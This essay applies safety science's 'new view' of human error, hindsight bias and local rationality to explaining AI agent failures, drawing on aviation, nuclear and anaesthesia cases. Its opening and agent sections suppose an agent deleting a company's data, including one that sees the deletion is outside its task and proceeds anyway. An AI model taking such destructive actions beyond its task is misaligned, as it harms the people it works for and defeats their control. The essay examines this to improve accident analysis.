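# Local rationality and the "new view" of human error as a way of explaining AI agent failures

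## What is the "new view" of human error, and why apply it to AI agents?

The "new view" of human error comes from safety science, the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them in fields such as aviation, medicine and nuclear power. Its supporters treat "human error" as a symptom of trouble in the system and the starting point for an inquiry. They contrast this with the "old view" that accidents happen because people make mistakes in otherwise safe systems. Both views were originally about people such as pilots, reactor operators and anaesthetists, but they are now also relevant to AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps to complete a task.

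Suppose an agent deletes a company's data. One investigator writes that the agent ignored its instructions, and another writes that a credential made for a small job could delete everything. Both statements may be true, but they lead to different repairs. A company that blames the ignored instructions will want a better model or a stricter prompt, while one that blames the credential will issue a narrower credential and may keep its model.

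### Two views of error

Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, a paper on aviation, states each view in three points, which amount to the following:

| | Old view | New view |
|---|---|---|
| What error is | The cause of many accidents | A symptom of trouble deeper inside the system |
| Where safety comes from | The system is basically safe, and unreliable people are the chief threat to it | No system is safe in itself; people pursue several conflicting goals at once and have to create safety |
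| How to make progress | Protect the system from people through selection, procedures, automation, training and discipline | Learn how errors connect to tools, tasks and surroundings, and change those |

Dekker, who opposes the old view, concedes that perhaps everyone in aviation human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) sides with the new one in principle. The old view still has a reasonable argument behind it. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, reconstruct how investigators of military crashes reasoned in 1947. The aircraft could fly, other pilots flew it successfully, and the pilot had the necessary data in the cockpit. The pilot was therefore the person closest to the crash who could have acted differently, so the investigators looked no further for a cause. Later surveys seemed to support this reasoning. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind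 Human Error*, cite studies that attributed 70 to 75 per cent of anaesthetic incidents to the human element, and others that attributed over 70 per cent of aviation incidents to the crew. But these percentages only record how investigators classified their cases, so they cannot show whether the classifications were right.

Dekker, Siegenthaler and Laursen (2007), who support the new view, want investigators to find out why an action made sense to the person at the time, since it may also make sense to others doing the same job. If it does, dismissing that person leaves a successor at risk of the same accident. This reasoning relies on the principle of local rationality, that people do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, attention and goals at the time.

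### From cockpit levers to the "new view"

Woods and Cook begin their history in 1796, when the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant, Kinnebrook, because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the matter empirically and found that observers differed widely. The method of the day required them to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw against the hairlines of a telescope. Firing Kinnebrook did not make this task easier, and astronomers made progress by redesigning the instruments and the task.

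Modern research on human error dates from the Second World War. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of that research, describes how Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist with the US Army Air Forces, investigated why the B-17 bomber had unusually many crash landings. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other, and pilots used them one after the other during the busiest part of the flight. Pilots were retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart.

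Paul Fitts and Richard Jones took this further in 1947. According to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022), they studied 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, gathered through interviews and written reports. They put "pilot error" in quotation marks. Pilots confused controls partly because some levers looked and felt alike, and partly because the throttle, mixture and propeller controls were, as Dekker notes, in different positions from one cockpit to another. A newspaper story apparently about the same research reported that half of the errors were substitutions, in which the pilot operated the wrong control, but its headline, *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, still attributed crashes to pilot error. A companion study, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), used the same method on 270 errors in reading instruments.

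Errors that pilots remember and volunteer cannot yield an error rate, because nobody counted the times pilots chose the right lever. The redesign provides better evidence, since Read and colleagues report that these errors virtually disappeared after it. If an error goes away when engineers change only the lever, the lever's design is part of the explanation. Woods and Cook add, however, that pilots often noticed a wrong movement in time, and that a wrong movement usually led to disaster only in combination with other circumstances.

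The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, brought the question to a much wider public. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor core overheated. The control room had a light showing that a signal had been sent to close the valve, but none showing whether it had closed. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that inappropriate operator action was the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident. It also found that poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room, and organisations' failure to learn from earlier incidents had contributed to that action. It held the utility, its equipment suppliers and the federal regulator responsible for these shortcomings. The commissioners wrote that, whether or not operator error "explains" this case, such an accident was "eventually inevitable". GAO's *Three Mile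 Island*, a 1980 review by the auditors of the US Congress, compared eight investigations and found that most agreed on a combination of factors, many of which the regulator had already known about.

Researchers then began to doubt the category of human error. In a 1983 position paper for Neville Moray and John Senders's NATO conference on human error, Erik Hollnagel questioned whether it exists as a phenomenon at all. According to Read and colleagues, he wanted researchers to study decisions and actions in a way that allows for ordinary variation in how people perform. In a paper for the same meeting, David Woods urged them to look behind the label "human error" to how design induces errors.

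*Behind Human Error* collected the results of the following decade. In it, Woods and colleagues argue that "human error" makes a bad stop rule. A stop rule determines where an investigation stops tracing causes backwards. One of their examples is an automated infusion controller for heart surgery. Its setup included a step that had no visible connection with how the device worked and appeared on only one page of a 40-page manual. Physicians often left this step out. The device gave no sign that anything was missing, and it was one of dozens that staff had to prepare under time pressure. Even after the omission contributed to an incident, staff found the step easy to forget. "The physician forgot a step" is accurate, and it would lead a hospital to provide more training. The fuller description also suggests a memory aid, or a device that does not need the step.

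The ideas behind the "new view" are older than the term. Le Coze (2022), in *The 'new view' of human error. Origins, ambiguities, successes and critiques*, credits Dekker with coining it in the early 2000s, drawing on ideas from Jens Rasmussen, Hollnagel and Woods. Dekker attributes the contrast between an old and a new view to slightly earlier writers, and Woods and Cook (1999), in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, had already given doctors a primer on much the same ideas. The term has never been very exact. Le Coze finds three versions of it in Dekker's work and discusses critics including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins.

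### Sharp end, blunt end and the two stories of an accident

Much of the new view depends on a distinction between the sharp end and the blunt end of a system, which Woods and colleagues take from the psychologist James Reason. People at the sharp end, such as pilots, surgeons and plant operators, act directly on the hazardous process. Those at the blunt end set the tools, rules, resources and pressures that people at the sharp end work with. Woods and colleagues include managers, system architects, designers and technology suppliers in this second group.

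In 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire after taking off from Miami and crashed, killing 110 people. Oxygen generators in the forward cargo hold had ignited. Employees of SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed the generators from other aircraft and had not fitted the shipping caps that cover the firing pins. Prosecutors charged the employees. The editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology* approved, calling the omission wilful negligence and arguing that people need some fear of prosecution if they do not do their jobs correctly.

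Dekker, drawing on the journalist William Langewiesche, retells the case from the point of view of the workers in the hangar. Seventy-two workers logged 910 hours replacing the generators. ValuJet's work card required a shipping cap on any generator that was not "expended", meaning any that could still fire. The mechanics were removing generators because they were "expired", meaning past their approved life, but an expired generator could still fire. Many of the mechanics were Spanish speakers working from technical English. No shipping caps were available in Miami.

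Cook, Woods and Miller (1998) name these two ways of telling it in *A Tale of Two Stories*, a report on patient safety. A first story is the quick account that blames someone, as the editor's does. A second story is the later account of the conditions that made the action likely. In medicine, first stories tend to be about notorious cases, such as an operation on the wrong leg, while second stories come from slow research into one kind of failure, such as bile duct injuries during keyhole surgery. A good second story also records what practitioners normally do to prevent such failures.

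Second stories can also have gaps. The empty shelf in Miami explains why nobody fitted a cap, but it does not explain why generators that could still fire then went into the hold of a passenger aircraft, and it leaves open whether anybody who noticed the missing caps spoke up. A frontline worker may have had a chance to stop the sequence, and an investigator who is satisfied with the work card and the empty shelf will not look for that chance.

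### The parts of an AI agent, and who controls them

An AI agent is also an assembly of parts, and several organisations usually contribute to it. The central part is the model, the trained network that takes in a situation and produces the next action. The developer trains the model, and so has the most influence over whether it follows an instruction or checks a guess before acting on it.

The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory, approval steps and ways to stop. A tool vendor, such as the maker of a coding assistant, typically builds it. The vendor decides whether the assistant pauses for human approval before it runs a destructive command.

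An agent's permissions are what the credentials available to it allow it to do, regardless of its instructions. The infrastructure provider, which hosts the databases and servers, decides what kinds of credentials exist and whether a customer can restrict one to a single job. The customer decides which credentials to issue and where to leave them.

Deployment design covers all choices about how an agent is used, including its scaffold, permissions, isolation from other systems, backups, monitoring and human review. The customer makes most of the choices beyond the scaffold and permissions, although the infrastructure provider may determine where backups are stored. Some developers sell a scaffold with the model, and some customers write their own.

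When an agent deletes a database, the agent is at the sharp end, and the developer, vendor, provider and customer are at the blunt end. Each of them has a commercial reason to prefer an account that traces the failure to someone else's part in it and stops there. Woods and colleagues saw the same thing in older industries, where a researcher's list of contributing factors could end up in a legal fight over who should pay.

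Another reason to apply the new view to agents is that companies now give them work that people used to do at the sharp end. When that work goes wrong, people can blame the model just as they once blamed the operator. Automation was itself one of the old view's remedies for unreliable people, and Woods and colleagues warned that organisations would keep adding a little more of it after each failure.

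The central question is therefore whether blaming an agent's judgment hides failures of permissions, scaffolding and deployment design. Blaming the design might also hide failures of judgment. Woods and colleagues were uneasy about their own side of the argument and opened their book with a parable about it. An operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Some "enlightened people" explain that the fault lies with the managers and designers. The designers protest that they followed the rules of their profession and could not have known the consequences. When a small voice reminds the enlightened people that they have the benefit of hindsight, they have no good reply.

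The converse matters in practice for agents. Suppose the agent in the opening example had recognised that the deletion was outside its task and gone ahead anyway. A narrower credential would have saved the data, but the same model would still be running for other customers, some of whom have not narrowed their credentials.

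## Why call error an attribution rather than a cause?

An attribution is a judgment about why something happened. According to the new view, "human error" is a judgment people make about an act after an accident, when they already know the outcome, so it cannot have caused the accident. The argument depends on how people use the term, what they need to know before they can use it, and where they stop looking for causes. The evidence on these points is mostly good, but it does not support everything that Dekker, in particular, concludes from it.

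### Cause, process and outcome

Suppose a nurse misreads a decimal point and gives a patient ten times the intended dose. If a colleague says that an error killed the patient, "error" refers to a cause. If the colleague says that the nurse made an error in reading the prescription, it refers to a flaw in how the nurse carried out the task. A pharmacist may also call the wrong figure on the chart an error, meaning an outcome. Dekker's *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist* lists these three uses and a fourth, in which the word is a judgment on what somebody did.

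Woods and Cook instead draw the main division between two uses of "human error". Researchers use the term for the processes and conditions that shape what people do, while employers, regulators and the public use it for a verdict they reach after the event. Maskelyne gave a verdict when he fired his assistant, while Bessel studied the conditions by measuring how far observers differed.

Writers cause confusion when they switch between these meanings without noticing. The aviation psychologist Robert Helmreich wrote in 2000 that errors result from fatigue, workload, fear, flawed decision making and other factors. Dekker, in *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*, objects that a flawed decision is already an error, so Helmreich is saying that errors cause errors. The objection is fair for flawed decision making, but it does not apply to fatigue or workload, which are not errors and could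 well explain some errors.

Hollnagel suggested replacing "human error" with "erroneous action", meaning an action that fails to produce the expected result or has an unwanted consequence. This phrase doesn't imply that the person is the cause, but whether an action counts as erroneous still depends on its outcome. By this definition, a surgeon who rightly chooses the safer of two operations has performed an erroneous action if the patient dies. Judging whether the surgeon decided well requires a standard other than the outcome.

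### Standards, observers and error counts

Whether an action counts as an error can depend on the standard used to judge it. In a flight-simulator study, Nadine Sarter and David Woods gave airline crews an aircraft with one underfilled fuel tank and no working gauge for that tank. The researchers expected the crews to follow the standard fuel procedure and eventually lose an engine and a hydraulic system. One flight engineer heard that the gauge was out and fed the engines in a non-standard way, in case anything else went wrong. None of the planned failures occurred. He had made an error by the standard of the procedure, but the result made his decision look like foresight. If he had mishandled the unfamiliar configuration and lost the aircraft, an investigator would probably have called the same decision reckless.

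Woods and Cook say that one can find any number of errors in any past episode by choosing a standard, even if the episode ended well. People usually look for errors only after a bad outcome, or at least a surprise, and whoever looks then decides which standard applies.

This is a problem for organisations that measure their safety by counting errors. Dekker illustrates it with a deliberately silly calculation. The United States had about 700,000 physicians, and medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year, or between 0.063 and 0.14 per physician. Its 80 million gun owners caused about 1,500 accidental deaths a year, or 0.000019 each. By this calculation, using the higher medical estimate, a doctor is about 7,500 times as likely as a gun owner to kill somebody by mistake.

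Dekker himself calls the comparison ridiculous. It ignores how often doctors treat people, how ill those people already are and how many of them would have died without treatment. A statistician could correct for some of this, so the joke alone is an argument only against careless counting. His more serious objection is that observers do not agree on what to count. An airline auditing scheme of the time had separate categories for procedural errors, such as entering the wrong altitude in the flight computer, and proficiency errors, such as not knowing how to use the computer's automated features. A pilot who enters a wrong altitude could belong in either category, because the observer sees the wrong number and has to guess whether the pilot mistyped it or did not understand the computer. Both are called errors, though they have different mechanisms and different remedies.

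Hollnagel and René Amalberti ran into the same difficulty when they tested an error-counting method in air traffic control. As Dekker describes the study, pairs of observers, one a psychologist and the other a controller, watched controllers work and classified their errors using a scheme both had been trained in. The two groups recorded substantially different numbers and kinds of error, with very few errors on both lists. Psychologists tended to attribute errors to mental lapses, such as inattention, while the observing controllers pointed to equipment, staffing and time. The controllers being watched then explained that some of these "errors" were deliberate strategies for handling problems neither observer had anticipated.

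Observers do sometimes agree on whether an error occurred. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 mishap reports from a national database. They agreed more often than chance would produce on whether the care was appropriate and whether human error was present, and their experience and type of practice made no apparent difference. However, the reviewers shared a profession and its standards, and they were reading written reports of cases that had already gone wrong, so their agreement could reflect a shared bias.

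Dekker concludes from the air traffic study that there is nothing inherently "true" about an error, and that a community of specialists makes errors real by agreeing on tools and labels. That conclusion does not follow from the study. Two radiologists can disagree about an X-ray even though one of them is right. The controllers' explanation also sounds like an ordinary correction of fact, since they knew what they had been trying to do and the observers did not. Dekker anticipates this reading and rejects it because he thinks that asking whose standard is right, even if the answer is the practitioner's, already assumes a single reality to check the answers against.

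The psychologists James Reason and Alan Hobbs were impatient with colleagues who deny that errors exist, and declined to pursue what they called a doubtful line of argument. Dekker complains that this dismisses the critics without answering them. The better answer to the critics is that counting errors has sometimes worked. Fitts and Jones's categories recorded what the pilot had confused with what, so an engineer could tell which levers to move or reshape. Broader schemes have worked less well, and the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen noted that large programmes to classify fragments of behaviour as errors had met with no significant success. A count of "procedural errors" is much less useful to an engineer than a count of pilots who pulled the gear lever when they wanted the flaps.

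### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

The best experimental support for the argument comes from research on how people judge events once they know the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. About 370 students at two Israeli universities read 150-word accounts of real but unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence giving one of four possible outcomes as the true one, and for most of them that sentence was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

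Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across different events and groups, and in every one, those who had read the reported outcome rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points overall.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, one group of students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8 on average, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. This result may matter more to an accident investigator than the probabilities do, because an investigator has to pick a few facts out of thousands. If investigators react as the students did, knowing the outcome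 will already have made some of those facts look like warnings.

Fischhoff conceded that some of the change could be reasonable. Someone who has seen several such wars and hears that the Gurkhas have won another should raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances. He therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points on average, which was less than before, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Another 94 students guessed how students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew it overestimated by 8.7 points how likely the other students had thought it was. Learning from experience does not excuse these mistakes, because the question was what someone without the information would have thought.

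The effect is moderate. Only about 2 per cent of the students who had read an outcome said it had been certain. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have also had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, 2021) used 890 participants to repeat the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found a clear effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) found no effect, though both also examined depressive symptoms and the two studies may have used the same participants. A study with a different design also supports hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than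 they had.

Woods and Cook distinguish hindsight bias, which makes an outcome look more foreseeable, from outcome bias, which makes the decision before it look worse. The main evidence for outcome bias among professionals comes from *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991). The researchers took 21 real cases in which anaesthesia had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care in the cases was appropriate.

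In 15 of the 21 pairs, the anaesthetists rated the same care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The raters were experts in the field, and the two versions of each case differed only in whether the injury was permanent, which the anaesthetist in the case could not have known at the time.

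Woods and Cook overstate this result. They write that the judges "consistently" found the care substandard after bad outcomes and up to standard after neutral ones, but every patient in the study came to some harm, and Caplan and colleagues found no significant effect in six of the pairs. The reviewers also relied on their own sense of prudent practice, so the study doesn't show how much more consistent an explicit standard would have made their judgments. It also can't show which group was right. A permanent injury may make reviewers too harsh, or a temporary one may make them too forgiving of poor care.

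The experiments therefore give good reason to distrust people's confidence when they say "they should have seen it coming", but they do not show that those involved could not have seen it. The experiments also apply to judgments about design, not only to judgments about operators. An engineer who knows that a crew pulled the wrong lever will find the lever's design more obviously dangerous than it looked when it was being designed.

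### Where an investigation stops

An investigator who traces an accident backwards can always look for an earlier cause. Suppose a nurse misread a decimal point because the print was faint. The print was faint because the ward had not replaced the printer cartridge, and the ward had not replaced it because it was trying to stay within its budget. Rasmussen argues in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding causes after an accident depends on a pragmatic stop rule, meaning that the investigator stops for a practical reason because the chain has no natural end.

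Some of these reasons have little to do with the accident. Dekker (2002), in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, mentions short deadlines, lack of money and political distaste for deeper questions. Another reason is that it is convenient to stop at a person, as the investigators of 1947 did with the pilots. Tracing causes further back also becomes harder once the chain reaches a person. An engineer can take a valve apart to find out why it stuck, but explaining why a person acted means reconstructing what they saw, knew and were trying to do, often from poor records.

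Surveys of human error report high percentages partly because investigators stop at the nearest person, and there is nearly always one to find. Woods and Cook (2002), in *Nine Steps to Move Forward from Error*, observe that people get stuck on the label, treating it as an explanation of what happened and a guide to what to do next. "The nurse made an error" fits poor eyesight, a faint printout and an interruption at the wrong moment equally well, and each needs a different remedy.

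### Can a person's choice still be a cause?

"Human error" is a judgment influenced by the outcome, and it explains little about how the accident happened. The person's act may still have been a cause, because an attribution can be true. A doctor who says that penicillin caused a rash is also making an attribution after the event, knowing the outcome, and may be right.

One of Dekker's own cases shows the difficulty. His *Field Guide* describes a Boeing 747 whose crew, with a typhoon approaching, tried to take off from a runway under construction and crashed. The runway was close and parallel to the intended one and still had all the lights and markings of a working runway. Pilots had complained for years that the airport was setting a trap for a dark and stormy night. The head of the country's aviation administration said that the signs and lights met international requirements and that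 human error had clearly led to the disaster.

Dekker presents the official's statement as the old view in its pure form, and it was certainly convenient for the authorities, but the official was right that the crew's choice of runway was a cause of the crash. Many philosophers hold that one event is a cause of another if changing the first, while leaving the rest of the situation alone, would have changed the second. The crew's choice passes this test, because this crash would not have happened if they had lined up on the right runway. The lights pass it too, since a crew facing a dark runway would probably have realised that something was wrong, so the official was wrong to treat the crew's choice as the only cause worth mentioning.

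The new view's own account of accidents also implies that the crew's choice can be a cause. Dekker and Woods and Cook both say that an accident results from several factors, each necessary but sufficient only together. This is a good argument against talking about "the" cause of an accident, but if the crew's choice was one of the necessary factors, the accident would not have happened without it.

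People always select a few causes from many conditions, whether or not they are explaining an accident. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré illustrated this with fire. When a dropped cigarette burns down a house, nobody calls the oxygen in the air a cause. But if a fire breaks out in a laboratory that was meant to exclude oxygen, people will blame the oxygen. What counts as "the cause" depends on what the speaker takes for granted, even though both fires needed oxygen. An investigator's interests determine which causes go into the report, but not which conditions made a difference.

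Dekker not only denies that accidents have a single cause but also advises investigators to stop looking for causes, and he writes that after an accident there is no truth, only versions. If that were so, we would have no more reason to believe his version of the 747 crash than the official's. It would also undercut the best evidence for the new view. Chapanis's rubber wheel and wedge are persuasive because changing the levers caused pilots to act differently. Woods is more moderate. He accepts that some actions are clearly erroneous but insists that an investigator still has to find out how they came about.

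Difference-making is an easy test to pass, since even the 747 crew's decision to become pilots made a difference. Calling their choice of runway a cause therefore settles very little. It does not show whether another crew would have made the same choice in the same weather, or whether dismissing this one would have made the next take-off any safer. The new view is strongest on these questions, and we can ask them without denying that the crew's choice was a cause.

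### Does the blame simply move upwards?

The designers in the parable of the wrong number had a fair complaint, because if "operator error" is a label that people apply with hindsight, so are "bad design" and "poor management". Managers and designers also work with limited knowledge, under deadlines and budgets. An investigator who excuses the operator on these grounds and then condemns the designer is applying the same kind of label to someone else.

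The new view also opposes shifting blame to people higher up an organisation. Dekker writes that systems thinking does not justify this, because neither success nor failure resides in any one person, department or device. Woods similarly argues that an inquiry should no more end at "designer error" than at "operator error". Designers have their own gaps in knowledge, competing goals and pressures, and an investigator should examine those too.

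This reply is consistent, but its proponents do not always write as if they believed it, and they can seem to shift the blame from operators to the people above them. In the same passage, Dekker describes people who err as receiving failure that comes from "higher up and farther away". Woods and Cook approvingly quote Reason's remark that operators tend to inherit a system's defects.

The reply leads to a different problem when it is applied consistently. If an investigator must explain the designer's act as well as the operator's, they must also explain the acts of the designer's manager, the regulator and the legislature that set the regulator's budget. Scott Snook, who studied how American fighter pilots came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, described where this can lead. He began each round of research angry and suspicious and ended it sympathetic. He asked what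 we have learned if nobody did anything wrong and nothing was abnormal.

Dekker answers that we have learned how normal work produces failure. The people and routines that usually produce success occasionally produce an accident, and there may be no broken part to find. This may correctly describe some accidents, but it is not much help to someone who has to decide what to change, because normal work contains thousands of things an organisation could alter, most of which would make no difference.

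If, as Rasmussen's stop rule suggests, the place where an investigation stops depends on its purpose, investigators can state their purpose and choose the stopping place accordingly. Researchers have proposed, for instance, reading accident reports for possible improvements instead of causes. A lawyer who needs to know who should pay will properly stop somewhere else. Woods and Cook say that researchers are bad at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be, but often good at predicting what kind. So an investigator who wants to prevent the next accident can reasonably stop at a condition that reliably produces one kind of error and that somebody can change.

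This rule may lead an investigator past the operator, as it did with the B-17's levers, but it is not guaranteed to. Suppose every nurse on the ward works from the same faint printouts, and one nurse never checks unusual doses with a colleague, though the others always do. A new printer cartridge would help, and the ward should buy one. But the nurse's habit of not checking would remain and could cause harm with the next ambiguous prescription, so an investigator who wants to prevent that would have to include the nurse's judgment among the causes.

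The evidence on hindsight, stop rules and observer disagreement supports the claim that "human error" is an incomplete explanation. It does not support the stronger claim that nobody's judgment was a cause. Even when somebody acted badly by a reasonable standard and a better decision would have prevented the harm, the investigator still has to say which standard that was, why the person fell short of it and whether anyone else would have done better.

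## What does it mean to say that an action made sense at the time?

An investigator who says that an action "made sense at the time" may mean that the person had reasons for acting, or that those reasons were good. Supporters of local rationality often word the principle to cover both. The research behind the principle, on how people decide with limited time and information, supports the first claim much better than the second.

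### From bounded to local rationality

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, disputed the assumption, common among economists in the 1950s, that people choose the best of all the options open to them. He argued that the human mind's capacity for solving complex problems is tiny compared with the problems it would have to solve to be objectively rational, and he called this limit bounded rationality. People cope by "satisficing", or settling for an option that is good enough.

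Woods and colleagues derive local rationality by combining Simon's limits with computer scientist Allen Newell's principle that people use what they know to pursue their goals. Finding, interpreting and combining evidence takes effort. In a developing emergency, evidence arrives gradually, and waiting for more means deciding not to act yet. Any finite problem-solver, human or machine, therefore has to work from a small part of the information that could matter. To explain an action, an investigator needs to know what information the person was using and what they were trying to achieve. The action may have been rational given that information and those goals, even if it was wrong.

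On this account, it is a mistake to judge a decision against an ideal calculation, because nobody in the situation could have carried it out, and it might not have helped anyway. Woods and Cook cite work by the psychologist John Payne and colleagues showing that simplified methods of choosing can produce more correct choices under time pressure. For example, a doctor who considers every possible cause of a haemorrhage while the patient bleeds is using a poor method, even if the logic is sound.

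However, this derivation does not establish that people make good use of what they consider. Simon's limits imply only that nobody can consider everything. Newell's principle does not establish it either, since someone can pursue a goal with the knowledge they have and do it badly.

### Knowledge, attention and conflicting goals

Woods and Cook group the influences on a decision under knowledge, attention (which they call "mindset") and goals. A person's knowledge may be wrong or incomplete. It may also be inert, meaning the person could recall it in an exam but does not think of it when it matters.

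Woods and colleagues describe an anaesthetist treating a man with congestive heart failure, which usually involves too much fluid in the circulation. This patient had too little, because of high blood sugar and a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water). The anaesthetist dealt with each abnormal reading separately and missed the connection between them. The patient had a heart attack, although he might have had one anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the anaesthetist misunderstood the physiology, relied on a simplification that usually works, or was too busy with the patient's low oxygen to think it through.

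Attention is limited too, and people have to keep deciding where to direct it. If they respond to every new signal, they never form a coherent picture of the situation, but if they ignore new signals, they may miss one that matters. Woods and Cook call it "fixation" when people keep to an early assessment despite later evidence against it. The early assessment is usually reasonable given what was known at the time, and some of the later evidence against it may be a false alarm. It usually takes a newcomer with a fresh view to break a fixation.

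Most jobs involve several goals, and these can conflict. An anaesthetist wants to protect the patient, but also to keep costs down, avoid lawsuits and stay on good terms with the surgeons. If a patient shows a hint of heart disease before an operation, further tests will delay surgery and may well find nothing. Skipping the tests will look careless if the patient's heart then fails, but always ordering them will annoy the surgeons, usually for no visible benefit.

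Some conflicts leave people with no safe choice. Woods and colleagues describe a double bind in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to do what they think it requires. Larry Hirschhorn studied a nuclear plant whose managers, after Three Mile Island, ordered staff to follow every written procedure exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another. Workers were in the wrong if they departed from a procedure or if they followed one that turned out to be inadequate. So staff quietly adapted the procedures, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

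The captain of an Air Ontario jet faced a similar dilemma at Dryden, Ontario, in 1989. According to Woods and Cook, the aircraft could not carry all the waiting passengers with enough fuel to reach its destination. The captain decided to leave some passengers behind, but the company overruled him and removed fuel instead, so the aircraft had to stop at Dryden to refuel. Freezing rain began there. The crew had to keep an engine running because the aircraft's auxiliary power unit was broken and the airport had no equipment for restarting jet engines, but safety rules prohibited de-icing with an engine running. The captain tried to take off with ice on the wings, and the aircraft crashed.

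People first thought the pilot had recklessly ignored an obvious danger. The official inquiry took four volumes to describe the organisational pressures behind the crash, including the sanctions he might have faced for stranding a full aircraft. He could still have refused to take off and accepted the consequences. The pressures explain why refusing would have been hard, but they don't settle whether he should have refused.

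### Efficiency and thoroughness

Hollnagel gave a more general account of such conflicts in a 2009 book on what he called the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Efficiency here means spending no more time and effort than a task needs, and thoroughness means making sure the conditions are right and the action will have no unwanted effects. People rarely have time to maximise both. They skip a check because they expect a colleague to do it later, or because it has never found anything, and they are usually right. The same habits therefore account for much successful work and some accidents.

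Airline crews waiting to take off in winter face a simple form of the trade-off. De-icing fluid wears off, so a crew stuck in the queue must choose between waiting a little longer and going back for more fluid, which adds delay and means rejoining the queue. Woods and colleagues mention several crashes in which crews had, in hindsight, waited too long.

Thoroughness can look foolish too. After an explosion crippled the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, controllers wanted to close a valve that supplied one of its fuel cells. With another cell already shut down, closing this valve would mean permanently losing two-thirds of the main ship's power supply. The flight director, Glynn Lunney, repeatedly asked them whether they were sure while the oxygen pressure kept falling. He later called this stalling. The explosion had already closed the valve, so asking gained him nothing, but he couldn't have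 known that.

The trade-off explains why people take shortcuts in general, but not whether a particular shortcut was a good one. That depends on how likely the skipped check was to find something, how bad the consequences would have been, and how much time and effort the check would have taken. People can misjudge these factors, and sometimes they do not consider them at all.

### Reconstructing a case from the inside

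*Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) sets out five steps for finding out how a situation looked to the people in it. Woods and colleagues published a case in 1994 that is detailed enough to show how the steps work. A patient developed hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure, during a coronary bypass operation. The team was using automated controllers to regulate the flow of drugs from bags into the patient's veins.

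The method begins with a plain account of events in the language of the people doing the job. Dekker wants investigators to leave out psychological terms at this stage, because a phrase such as "loss of situation awareness" sounds like a finding before anyone has shown evidence for it. In the operating room, the patient's systolic blood pressure was above 160 when the surgeons opened the chest. A physician started sodium nitroprusside, a potent drug that lowers blood pressure, through one of five controllers. When the controller sounded an alarm, the team checked the tubing, found a closed valve, opened it and restarted the controller. The alarm soon sounded again. By then the pressure was falling, so the physician switched the controller off.

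The pressure kept falling, to below 60. Extra fluid did not help, but repeated injections of drugs that raise blood pressure did, and the team quickly put the patient on bypass. Later they found that the nitroprusside bag, which had been full before the operation, was empty. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

The investigator next divides a long sequence into episodes, starting a new one wherever people's actions or the state of the process changed. The investigator also has to choose a starting point and explain why. The first alarm is a reasonable choice here, but it leaves out the start of the day, when somebody assembled the controller in a way that let the drug run freely. A full investigation would have to go back to the assembly.

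For each episode, the investigator then works out what was happening and what data people could have had. The next step, which is harder, is to establish what they were trying to do, what they knew and which of the data they noticed. Dekker separates these steps because investigators with hindsight tend to assume people noticed all the available data.

| Episode | What the controller was doing | What the team could see | What they were trying to do |
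|---|---|---|---|
| Valve closed | No drug could flow, so the sensor detected no drops | An alarm and high blood pressure | Get the drug flowing |
| Valve open | The drug ran in a continuous stream, so the sensor still detected no separate drops | The same alarm, and falling blood pressure | Stop a drug the patient no longer seemed to need |
| Controller off | The power was off, but the drug kept running | A controller that was off, and dangerously low blood pressure | Raise the pressure and find out why it was low |

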